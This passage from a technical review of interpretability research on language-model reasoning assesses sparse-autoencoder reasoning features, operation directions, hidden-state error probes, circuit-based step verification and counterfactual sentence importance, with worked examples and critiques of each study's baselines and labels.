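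### Testing whether the features are cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often contrastive searches find cue words instead of reasoning. They define a genuine reasoning feature by three criteria:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It does not respond to ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
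3. It stays about as active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary or style but keeps the logic.

They began with a standard search. For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in each of 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general web text, all cut to 64 tokens. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d, a measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

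The top 100 features became the candidates. The researchers repeated this for 22 configurations, which varied the model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. The six models had 2 to 12 billion parameters. One reasoning dataset contained hard mathematics problems and the other covered general questions.

The candidates separated reasoning from ordinary text fairly well, with an average d between 0.6 and 1.04. But in the Gemma 3 models, the lists for the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features. A feature of reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so most of the candidates were probably responding to something narrower.

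To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. Their eight methods included putting three tokens at the start of a passage, scattering them through it and replacing random words with them. They classified each feature by the method that had the strongest effect. An increase of d = 0.2 counted as a weak effect and 0.8 as a large one.

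In the 14 main configurations, 45 to 90% of the candidates met at least the weak standard for increased activation. Across all 22, the range was 43 to 96%. Among the main configurations, the candidates were least sensitive to tokens in one layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Even there, inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised their average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 measured on real reasoning.

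The result depends heavily on the standard used. Only 23 to 66% of candidates in the main configurations showed a large effect, and only 1 to 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models. The insertion test alone therefore doesn't show that most candidates are simple word detectors.

Ma and colleagues put the features that passed this test through a harder one, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to find counterexamples:

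1. Gemini looked at passages that activated the feature and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
2. It wrote ordinary passages that contained the pattern, and paraphrases of the reasoning passages that avoided it.
3. The researchers ran both kinds of passage through the model. An ordinary passage counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning passage. A paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
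4. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once they had three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then gave a final verdict on the feature.

One feature was highly active on a trace that solved a problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, in the first person, with phrases like "I need to". The feature was also active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee that used words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It was inactive when Gemini rewrote the sticker trace without the first person, although the new version still subtracted 4 from 7.

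The researchers tested 248 features this way in the main configurations and 126 more in the other eight. None met all three criteria.

### Why sparsity favors cue words

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why sparse autoencoders might prefer cue words. They describe an activation during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue shared by many traces, such as the word "wait". The other part, g, represents everything that varies between equally good ways of writing the same reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over n other directions, and its squared coordinates sum to 1 on average. The numbers a and b set the size of each part.

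The sparse code z minimizes a version of the standard sparse autoencoder loss, with λ as the weight of the penalty:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The matrix W contains all the correct directions. Without the sparsity penalty, the code would reconstruct h perfectly, so any reconstruction error comes from that penalty. The solution shrinks every coordinate toward zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate with magnitude below λ/2 to exactly zero.

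Suppose λ = 0.2, so the code removes 0.1 from each coordinate. A cue of size 1 is still read as 0.9. Now let b = 1 and spread the rest of the reasoning over 100 directions. A typical coordinate is then 1/√100 = 0.1, which is right at the cutoff. With 900 directions it is about 0.033, and nearly everything disappears. The theorem puts an upper bound on how much survives on average:

recovered energy ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

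For 100 directions, u = 1 and the bound is about 0.48. For 900 directions, u = 3 and the bound is about 0.003. The true values are lower, about 0.15 and 0.0004, according to an exact formula in the proof. In both cases the original energy was 1, the same as the cue's. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The theorem explains how a sparse autoencoder could keep "wait" and lose the reasoning around it. But it assumes that the reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is the point in dispute. If a model always represented backtracking in the same direction, that direction would behave like v₁ and the autoencoder would keep it. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder already has the right directions, whereas a real one learns its directions during training. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is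 simplified and present it as motivation for the experiments, which have to provide most of the evidence.

### How much the challenge rules out

One reply is that the criteria are too strict. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict, and some of their counterexamples are debatable. They count a passage about packing china as ordinary text, although it plans the job in order and includes the sentence "I need to wrap the plates separately." If planning is a reasoning operation, a planning feature should respond to this passage as well as to a plan for a proof.

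Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem and lose the reasoning. In one original passage, the writer plans how to answer a question about AI research and which areas to discuss. The paraphrase simply states that generative AI is advancing quickly. It keeps the topic but drops the planning, so a feature that tracks planning should turn off. The sticker example is more convincing because its paraphrase keeps the subtraction.

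The search for counterexamples was also very thorough. Gemini wrote five passages of each kind per round, so it had up to 50 attempts to find three that worked. Many useful features might fail under such a search, and the study did not run the same procedure on a feature that researchers already understand well. Without that comparison, it is hard to interpret the finding that none of the features passed. It would help to know how often each feature fails on text that was not written as a counterexample.

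Another reply is that an operation may be spread across several features. Ma and colleagues accept this possibility, and the random swaps in Pythia are weak evidence for it. *The Culture Within* (2026) gives a clearer example from a different kind of decision, whether three models would resist a cultural norm in the prompt that conflicted with the country in question. In Qwen, one feature predicted the response with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, close to the 0.91 to 0.92 for the full activations. In Llama and Gemma, the best single feature reached only 0.62 and 0.66, while all the active features together reached 0.72 and 0.79. The features also predicted the response much better than they controlled it. If reasoning operations are similar, testing features one at a time will usually miss operations that the model does represent.

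Analyzing single tokens may also be part of the problem. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* argues that single-token features miss information about a whole step, such as a change of direction, and proposes an autoencoder for steps. That seems a sensible response to the sensitivity to individual words, although a step-level feature could still pick up a writing style.

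The reply that steering works is the weakest of the three. Venhoff and colleagues clearly changed how often their models backtracked, but Ma and colleagues point out that a feature that makes the model write "wait" could do the same, because the model has already learned how to continue after that word. One test would be to amplify the feature while preventing the model from writing the usual cue words. If the model still backtracked, the feature would affect more than word choice.

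Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test on three features in a Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%, so their summary of "minimal changes" on benchmarks understates the effect. The last two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering had probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. The test used only one steering strength and provides little evidence about whether the features represent reasoning.

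The challenge succeeds against the common practice of calling a feature "reflection" or "planning" because it is more active on reasoning traces, but it doesn't show that models have no representation of these operations. The theorem about sparsity doesn't apply to Venhoff's vectors, for instance, because they are averages of full activations, although an average can still pick up cue words.

### Operations in the middle layers

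Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked for operations in the full activations and controlled for wording much more carefully than the earlier studies. They divided mathematical traces into eight operations:

- extracting information from the problem
- translating it into formal notation
- breaking the problem into parts
- recalling a formula or rule
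- deduction
- algebra
- arithmetic
- stating the final answer

GPT-5 labeled passages from 500 to 700 correct responses for each combination of model and dataset. In a sample of 84 passages, its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators 76.2% of the time, so about a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

For each operation, the researchers computed a difference-of-averages direction against all the other passages and measured how well it identified the operation in new passages. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the words in each passage and another on its position in the trace. These are the average AUROCs for two of the models:

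| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

In the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the activations beat the words by a smaller margin of 0.041. Performance was best in the middle layers.

Several other checks support the same conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was still 0.919 on passages that contained words typical of a different operation, and at least 0.916 when the researchers compared only passages from similar positions. The same directions reached 0.938 on GPQA Diamond without retraining. Common words such as "so" and "the" had similar activations in the early layers whatever the operation, but their activations differed by operation in the middle layers, a pattern that a detector for particular words could not produce.

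The surrounding context contributes to this signal. Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it. This weakened the match with the passage's operation. As a control, they labeled passages from a Harry Potter novel by their role in the text, such as asking a question or making an assertion. Those labels were much harder to read from the activations (0.665 at the best layer), and blocking the context did not weaken the match overall.

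These results are the best evidence so far that models represent reasoning operations. But the words-only classifier was a weak baseline, because it counted the words in a passage while ignoring their order and all earlier text. GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain enough to tell the operations apart. The activations may only summarize what a careful reader would notice. Jeong and colleagues also did not steer the model with their directions, so it isn't known whether the model uses them to reason.

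### Which operation, and how well

Even a perfect detector of operations would not measure reasoning quality. In the example of the company's age, a model is doing arithmetic whether it writes 2026 − 1987 = 39 or 2026 − 1987 = 49. Evidence that a model represents which operation it is performing is useful, but it doesn't show that the model represents whether it has performed the operation well.

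Jeong and colleagues tested whether directions computed from correct traces could identify an operation like deduction even when the model performed it incorrectly. They took traces in which Qwen3-8B had reached a wrong answer and had GPT-5 mark the passages with explicit errors, such as bad arithmetic, misapplied formulas or invalid logical steps. The directions identified the operation almost as well in the faulty passages (AUROC 0.955) as in sound passages from the same traces (0.971).

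The drop was clearest for deduction and arithmetic, with little difference for recall. Errors therefore affect these directions slightly, but an average difference of 0.016 is far too small to judge an individual step by, and it might only mean that faulty passages are worded less typically.

Steering has the same limitation. A backtracking vector makes a model more likely to reconsider, whether or not it has made a mistake. This helps if the model has answered 49, but if it has answered 39, reconsidering wastes tokens and might introduce an error. Galichin and colleagues' accuracy scores come closer to measuring quality, but they count only final answers, which can be right despite bad reasoning. A feature for checking would be evidence of self-monitoring if it were more active after errors than after correct steps with similar wording, but none of these studies made that comparison.

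Detectors for operations could still help by finding the deductions in a long trace, so that another tool could assess their validity. That tool needs to be trained on correct and incorrect examples of the same operation, because comparing reasoning with ordinary text, or deduction with arithmetic, can't reveal what distinguishes a good deduction from a bad one. Error detectors trained on activations or transcoder features come closer to making this comparison.

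## Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong

When a model gets a problem wrong, a tool could detect that the answer is wrong, locate the step that made it wrong, or explain how the network produced that step. Suppose a model is calculating the age of a company founded in 1987 and writes 2026 − 1987 = 49. A detector would flag the answer, and a locator would point to the subtraction. An explanation might be that the network got the units digit right but failed to reduce the tens digit after borrowing from it.

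Locating an error also requires a standard for what counts as a bad step. The bad step can be the first one that doesn't follow from what came before (local validity) or the one after which the model no longer reaches the right answer (recovery). A model that writes 49, checks it and corrects it to 39 has made an invalid step but recovered from it. A model could also fail without making an invalid step, for example by choosing a method that takes too long to finish.

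Invalid steps often don't undermine the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 24 of 237 traces contained a reasoning error but reached the right answer. In eight of them, the model made the error while exploring or repaired it before concluding. Seven errors were in side claims, and seven were calculation errors that didn't change the conclusion. Only two traces had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

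### Predicting whether the answer is right

Detection is the simplest task and the most studied. Reasoning models often reach one answer, then continue and reach another. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. They split each trace where words such as "wait" marked a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each part. The probe, a small classifier, then predicted the grade from the last layer's activations at the end of the part.

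Probes on DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic questions. Two probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.56 and 0.63 on the logic questions. A probe trained on logic ranked mathematics answers fairly well (0.74 to 0.81), but its confidence no longer matched how often the answers were right. Stopping a model once the probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy, so a detector can be useful even if it can't find the mistake.

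*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) probed the last token of complete traces. On 200 new mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.72 to 0.85 for the other four models with published results on this test. The activations contained information that the models did not express when asked, since their stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

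The researchers then tried to use the signal to fix errors. Steering against the error direction gained at most four percentage points. Choosing the trace with the lowest error score worked no better than a majority vote, and asking the model to revise flagged answers didn't help. Copying activations from a correct trace into a wrong one often made the output incoherent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", unlike the representations of facts that methods such as ROME can edit.

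That conclusion is too strong. Copying activations between traces with different wording would probably disrupt a model whatever the activations represented, because the positions don't correspond. In one test, subtracting the error direction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 47%, but these percentages fit a set of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

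Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to an explanation in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), judges a step by how the network computed it. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and avoided reasoning models because their searching and backtracking would make single steps harder to study.

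1. They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks and put the transcoders in place of the blocks. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and uses at most 128 of them for any token.
2. For each step of a trace, they computed an attribution graph at the step's last token.
3. They pruned the graph to the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and summarized it as a list of statistics. These include the number of active features, the model's certainty about the next token, the strength of the features in the graph, their distribution across layers, and how densely they are connected.
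4. They trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

The steps came from the model's solutions to arithmetic expressions, Boolean (true-or-false) expressions and GSM8K word problems. For the expressions, the researchers kept a label only if a larger Llama model and an automatic recalculation agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. On about 700 steps from the expressions, the larger model's labels matched the human consensus 84.1% of the time. Most of the disagreements were on steps after an earlier error, so the researchers discarded everything after the first incorrect step in each trace. CRV therefore uses the standard of local validity, and its data can't be used to tell whether the model would have recovered from an error.

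The table gives the AUROC for each type of problem, including tests on types the classifier had not seen in training.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| CRV trained on Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| CRV trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

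When the training and test problems were of the same type, CRV clearly beat the best baseline, which in each case used only the model's output scores for possible next tokens. Probes that read the average of the activations over a step did worse than that baseline, at 0.53 to 0.56, and a probe that read only the last token did slightly worse again. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the averaging probes worked best on the token embeddings, before the network had computed anything. These results are surprisingly poor next to those of Zhang and colleagues, who, however, judged answers instead of steps. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a baseline that reads the written step, though a calculator would catch most of the arithmetic mistakes.

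Only 0.2% of Boolean steps, 1.2% of arithmetic steps and 6.6% of GSM8K steps were wrong, so a high AUROC is less useful than it sounds. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 arithmetic steps, it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors but also flag about 366 correct steps, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. To catch the same share of errors in Boolean or GSM8K problems, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps.

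CRV transferred poorly between types of problem. The classifier trained on arithmetic slightly beat the best baseline on Boolean expressions, but every other transfer fell short of the baseline, and two did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different domains leave different signatures in the graph. The classifier may instead have learned which steps tend to go wrong in each dataset, such as those with many numbers, which wouldn't transfer either. Training on all three types restored most of the performance, so one classifier can cover several domains if it is trained on errors from each.

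*CodeCircuit* (2026) applies a similar method to code and reports signatures of correctness that hold across programming languages. This doesn't contradict the transfer results, since two programming languages have more in common than Boolean logic and word problems do. But the evidence for a universal signature is a set of plots in which correct and incorrect code overlap heavily.

It is also unclear how much the shape of the graph matters. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics about the strength and influence of features lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.883, while leaving out those about the graph's connections lowered it only to 0.909. Zhao and colleagues also highlight the total number of active features, which probably grows with the length of the text so far because each token can activate up to 128 features per layer. Later steps may also be more likely to contain errors, so a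 baseline using only length and position would have been a valuable check.

The best evidence that CRV can help explain errors comes from two interventions. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the remaining 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph for that step contained a very active feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 + 7 = 21 and then got the right answer, 147. In the other intervention, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model changed its answer for −(5 + 4 × 9) from −42 to the correct −41.

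These are only two examples, and the researchers knew the right step when they chose what to change. Suppressing a multiplication feature would also hurt the model wherever it should multiply, so such a feature is not an error feature. Still, this explanation is more specific than any a probe can give. It is also compatible with the failed interventions by Yuan and colleagues, who tried to remove errors in general, while Zhao and colleagues corrected the choice of one operation.

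The researchers estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler methods. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end GPUs, and the method needs a new attribution graph for every step. They present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor.

### The step that ruins a trace

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used the standard of recovery. Their central measure is the continuation value, the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from a given point:

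V(t) = P(correct final answer | the problem and steps 1 to t)

To estimate it, they cut a trace after step t, let the model continue several times, and counted how often it got the right answer. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at that point or any later point in the same trace, which has T steps:

V*(t) = max[V(t), V(t + 1), …, V(T)]

This value can only stay the same or fall as the trace goes on. The researchers considered a trace unrecoverable once it was at or below 0.1, and sorted incorrect traces into three types:

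- **Capability gap:** the best reachable value is at or below 0.1 from the start.
- **Ruined trace** (called a PIT in the paper): the value starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or lower partway through. The step where this happens is the one to locate.
- **Near miss:** the value stays above 0.1 to the end, although the trace gives a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The right answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. In this invented trace, each continuation value comes from eight attempts.

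| Step | What the model writes | V | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Add the multiples of 3 and of 5, then subtract those counted twice | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | There are 34 multiples of 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Check: 3 × 33 = 99, so there are 33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | There are 20 multiples of 5, and 7 numbers counted twice | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 33 + 20 − 7 = 46 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 is the first invalid step, but the model recovers from it, so step 4 is the step that ruins the trace. Step 5 is valid given step 4. Under the labeling rule of Zhao and colleagues, step 2 would be the error and steps 3 to 5 would not be in the data. If two of the eight attempts from step 5 had corrected the mistake, V* would have ended at 0.25 and the trace would be a near miss. If every attempt from every point had failed, it would be a capability gap.

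Subhnil and colleagues collected 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion, on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. They merged short paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens, and usually ran 8 or 16 continuations from each point they tested. About 53% of the larger model's incorrect traces were capability gaps, 38% were ruined traces and 9% were near misses.

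Their main detector, the confidence probe, uses the activations for each step at two layers to predict whether the final answer will be right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. For the larger model, a text-only baseline scored 0.77 using 11 statistics, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks its work or backtracks. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe would have to beat the baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, but the difference was only 0.036.

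The probe's performance also depended on the type of failure. For the larger model, it rated 81% of ruined traces, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses as at least 50% likely to be correct. These high miss rates partly reflect the 50% cutoff. About 83% of all traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe should rate a trace as probably wrong only on strong evidence. Flagging traces at a lower probability of error would catch more errors but produce more false alarms.

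The difference between ruined traces and near misses is more informative. In the larger model, the probe was 12.5 points more likely to miss ruined traces than near misses, even after the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success. In the smaller model, the difference was only 3.7 points. Perhaps the model has often settled on a wrong answer by the end of a ruined trace, just as it would settle on a right one, but is still undecided in a near miss. The study did not test this explanation.

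The order can also reverse. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same activations, using continuation values as labels for incorrect traces, and the probe tended to score ruined traces lower than near misses. The training procedures differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. A probe's confidence reflects how researchers trained it as well as what the model represents.

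To locate the step that ruined a trace, the researchers compared probes with a rule that uses only the trace's length. For a trace with L steps, the rule predicts:

step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule chooses the step a fixed fraction f of the way through a trace, with f fitted on other traces. With f = 0.75, for example, it would choose step 15 of a 21-step trace. The rule does well because the steps it is meant to find usually come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

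For the smaller model, a probe trained directly to locate the step where reasoning goes wrong, with access to the whole trace, came within two steps of the right one 46.3% of the time. The length rule did so 46.9% of the time and beat the probe in all ten training runs. The only probe tested on the larger model estimates continuation values, and it scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

The activations may still contain information about the location. Averaging five of the smaller model's probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one training setup and by 1.7 points under another, though the 1.7-point gain could have been chance. Part of the problem was that the program that saved the activations often read them too early. For about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

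The labels are also noisy. If a model has a 20% chance of recovering from some point, eight independent attempts will all fail about 17% of the time, so a recoverable point can look unrecoverable. For the smaller model, 84 of 815 ruined traces changed failure type under a separate set of continuations. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main reason the probes did not do better. They also point out that the best reachable value depends on what the model writes later, so a monitor reading an unfinished trace may be unable to determine it exactly.

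The token limit may distort the labels too. The original traces could have about 16,000 tokens, but each continuation had to finish within 4,096. On a problem that needs a long solution, every early continuation could run out of tokens, and the trace might then look like a capability gap even if a later mistake ruined it. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), one small model could solve 0% of problems from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192, leaving out problems it solved almost immediately. For another small model, the share stayed at 10 to 12%.

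### Whether the two studies conflict

CRV seems to find errors that the probes on Qwen3 could not locate, but the two studies gave their tools different tasks.

| | CRV | Probes on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ordinary chat model, 8B | Reasoning models, 4B and 8B |
| Problems | Expressions and school word problems | Hard mathematics |
| Length of a step | Usually a line or two | At least 400 tokens |
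| Bad step | First invalid step | Step after which the model rarely recovers |
| Source of labels | A larger model, plus recalculation for expressions | Repeated continuations |
| Input | Statistics from attribution graphs | Activations at two layers |
| Task | Score each step separately | Choose one step in a failed trace |

The results are compatible. An invalid multiplication takes up most of a one-line step, but it might be only a few tokens in a 400-token block. The multiplication is invalid as soon as the model writes it, but whether it ruins the trace depends on what the model does afterward. Even a perfect test of validity would flag step 2 in the invented example, which is wrong by the standard of recovery.

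The studies also used different baselines. Zhao and colleagues did not compare CRV with a length rule, and Subhnil and colleagues did not try attribution graphs for locating steps. Subhnil and colleagues used transcoder features for a different task, distinguishing capability gaps from ruined traces. For the larger model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72 with these features, compared with 0.65 with activations and 0.67 for the best baseline that used neither. This suggests transcoders can make some information easier to find, but they gave the classifier at least 40 times as many inputs, which may account for part of the gain.

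In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tried to locate the first invalid step from activations alone. They treated a trace as a path through activation space and looked for an unusual jump. One version of their detector used the correct labels even at test time, to measure how much signal exists. A second version was trained to reproduce the first version's scores without the labels. It beat other methods on data similar to its training data but failed on new models and datasets. The version with labels transferred well, but this is weak evidence of a general error signal because it was given labels showing which steps were correct.

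### Faulty reasoning or a hard problem

A detector can do well by recognizing hard problems without judging the reasoning at all. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten attempts and a hard problem right in one of ten. A detector that gave every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard problem the same low score, would have an AUROC of 0.90. But it couldn't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. Bulut shows why by splitting the AUROC in two:

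AUROC = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

Here λ is the share of comparisons between a right and a wrong attempt that involve the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, and the detector scores 0.5 on those comparisons and 0.988 on the rest. If a study collects only one trace per problem, λ is zero, so even a very high AUROC could come entirely from differences in problem difficulty.

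To test how well difficulty alone predicts success, Bulut predicted the outcome of each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 traces from DeepSeek's R1, this gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using any of the reasoning, even though most problems had only one other attempt. Published probes score in the same range.

Bulut also rebuilt an earlier probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a trace. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, and this within-problem score stayed at chance throughout the first 512 tokens. A probe designed for within-problem comparisons scored slightly higher, at 0.556. These results are strong evidence against very early predictions of success, but weaker evidence about probes that read a whole trace, because the model may make its mistake later.

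Some evidence suggests that error scores later in a trace reflect more than the problem's difficulty. Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem in four ordinary models, and the wrong traces had higher error scores on average. The effect ranged from very small to moderate (Cohen's d of 0.13 to 0.69), and only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong traces. In the one reasoning model they tested, the wrong traces had lower scores on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

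*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe on the model's activations during the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether it would answer logic questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, a baseline that combined the model's token probabilities with simple facts about the question did about as well. But across 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so it was not detecting difficulty alone. A language model trained to read the same text did about as well, so much of the information was available in the text itself.

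These tests excluded traces that had already stated an answer. In an earlier experiment, Kirin cut the text at the final-answer line, but later found that 56% of the responses had given the correct conclusion before that line. A probe could succeed on those responses by checking the stated answer, without judging the reasoning.

Difficulty may also explain part of CRV's performance. CRV kept its advantage when Zhao and colleagues separated the arithmetic expressions by number of operators, so it wasn't just detecting long expressions. But individual steps also differ in difficulty. For example, multiplying −9 by 54 is harder than adding 5 and 9. The researchers also built the graph just before the model wrote a step. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.703 before the step and 0.702 after it, so the graph was no better at identifying errors once the model had made them. This could be because CRV was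 detecting hard steps, or because the model might have chosen the wrong operation before it started writing. On arithmetic, the AUROC rose from 0.860 to 0.925, which suggests that the graph also captured something about how the model carried out the step.

Comparing steps within one trace removes differences between problems. In the data from Subhnil and colleagues, the confidence probe differed very little between steps in this comparison. For the larger Qwen3 model, the probe's predicted chance of success was 3.5 points lower at the step that ruined a trace than at the other steps. When the comparison was limited to steps at similar positions, the gap shrank to 0.5 points, and the smaller model showed no detectable gap.

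A more direct test would have a model write the same step many times, then compare its activations when it gets the step right and when it gets it wrong. The problem and the earlier reasoning would be the same each time, so neither could explain a difference in the activations.

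## Which written steps the answer depends on

Checking whether a step is sound doesn't show whether it affected the answer. For example, a model may recall an answer and then write out a correct derivation. Researchers therefore try to measure how much the answer depends on each part of a trace.

### Replacing a sentence

A simple method is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues collected 100 answers at each point this way and found that calculations changed the answers most. But this method underrates plans. A decision to convert a number to decimal may determine the final answer, but a model forced to answer right after deciding hasn't done the conversion yet.

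Counterfactual importance is measured by letting the model finish its reasoning. Like continuation value, it requires running the model many times from the same point.

1. The researchers cut a trace just before a sentence, S, and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, T.
2. They cut the trace just after S and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. They discard the runs from step 1 in which T means roughly the same as S. To judge this, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8.
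4. They compare the final answers of the two groups.

The formula is:

importance(S) = D[p(answer | T replaces S, T ≉ S) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The sum covers every answer a:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Take the earlier problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and suppose the model always answers 19 or 20. With S in place, 80% of runs answer 19. When a different sentence replaces S, only 40% do. The importance of S is then:

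0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.277 + 0.659 = 0.38

A sentence that made no difference would score 0. The filter in step 3 matters because a model often restates the removed sentence in other words. If half of the replacements meant the same as S, 60% of the unfiltered runs would give the answer 19, and the score would fall to 0.10.

The score doesn't distinguish helpful sentences from harmful ones.

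Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types: setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, computing, managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking), consolidating results, checking, and stating the final answer. Computing was the most common type, at 32.7% of sentences. Planning made up 15.5% and managing uncertainty 14.0%.

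Planning and backtracking sentences had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems. In the real trace for the 66666 problem, the model first headed toward the wrong answer, 20, and its expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and its expected accuracy rose sharply, though forced answers did not show this turning point.

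A step can score low even when the argument needs it. If a model working out a company's age doesn't write 2026 − 1987 = 39 in one sentence, it will probably write it in the next, so the subtraction would score close to zero even though the answer depends on it. Replacements for calculations also rarely differ in meaning from the original, which leaves few runs to compare and makes the scores noisy. Counterfactual importance is good at finding where a trace could have gone another way, but those places aren't necessarily the steps that justify the conclusion.

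The researchers also use these runs to measure how one sentence affects another. They take the chance that a later sentence, or a similar one, appears when S is kept, and subtract the chance that it appears when a different sentence replaces S. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In an incorrect trace, it counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got 89 instead of 90. It then wrote that this seemed "quite a large difference". That expression of doubt raised the chance of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points each, but it didn't improve the reasoning, and the model never found the missing 4.

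### Attention and masking

Resampling takes a lot of compute, because a trace of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods that use the model's internals.

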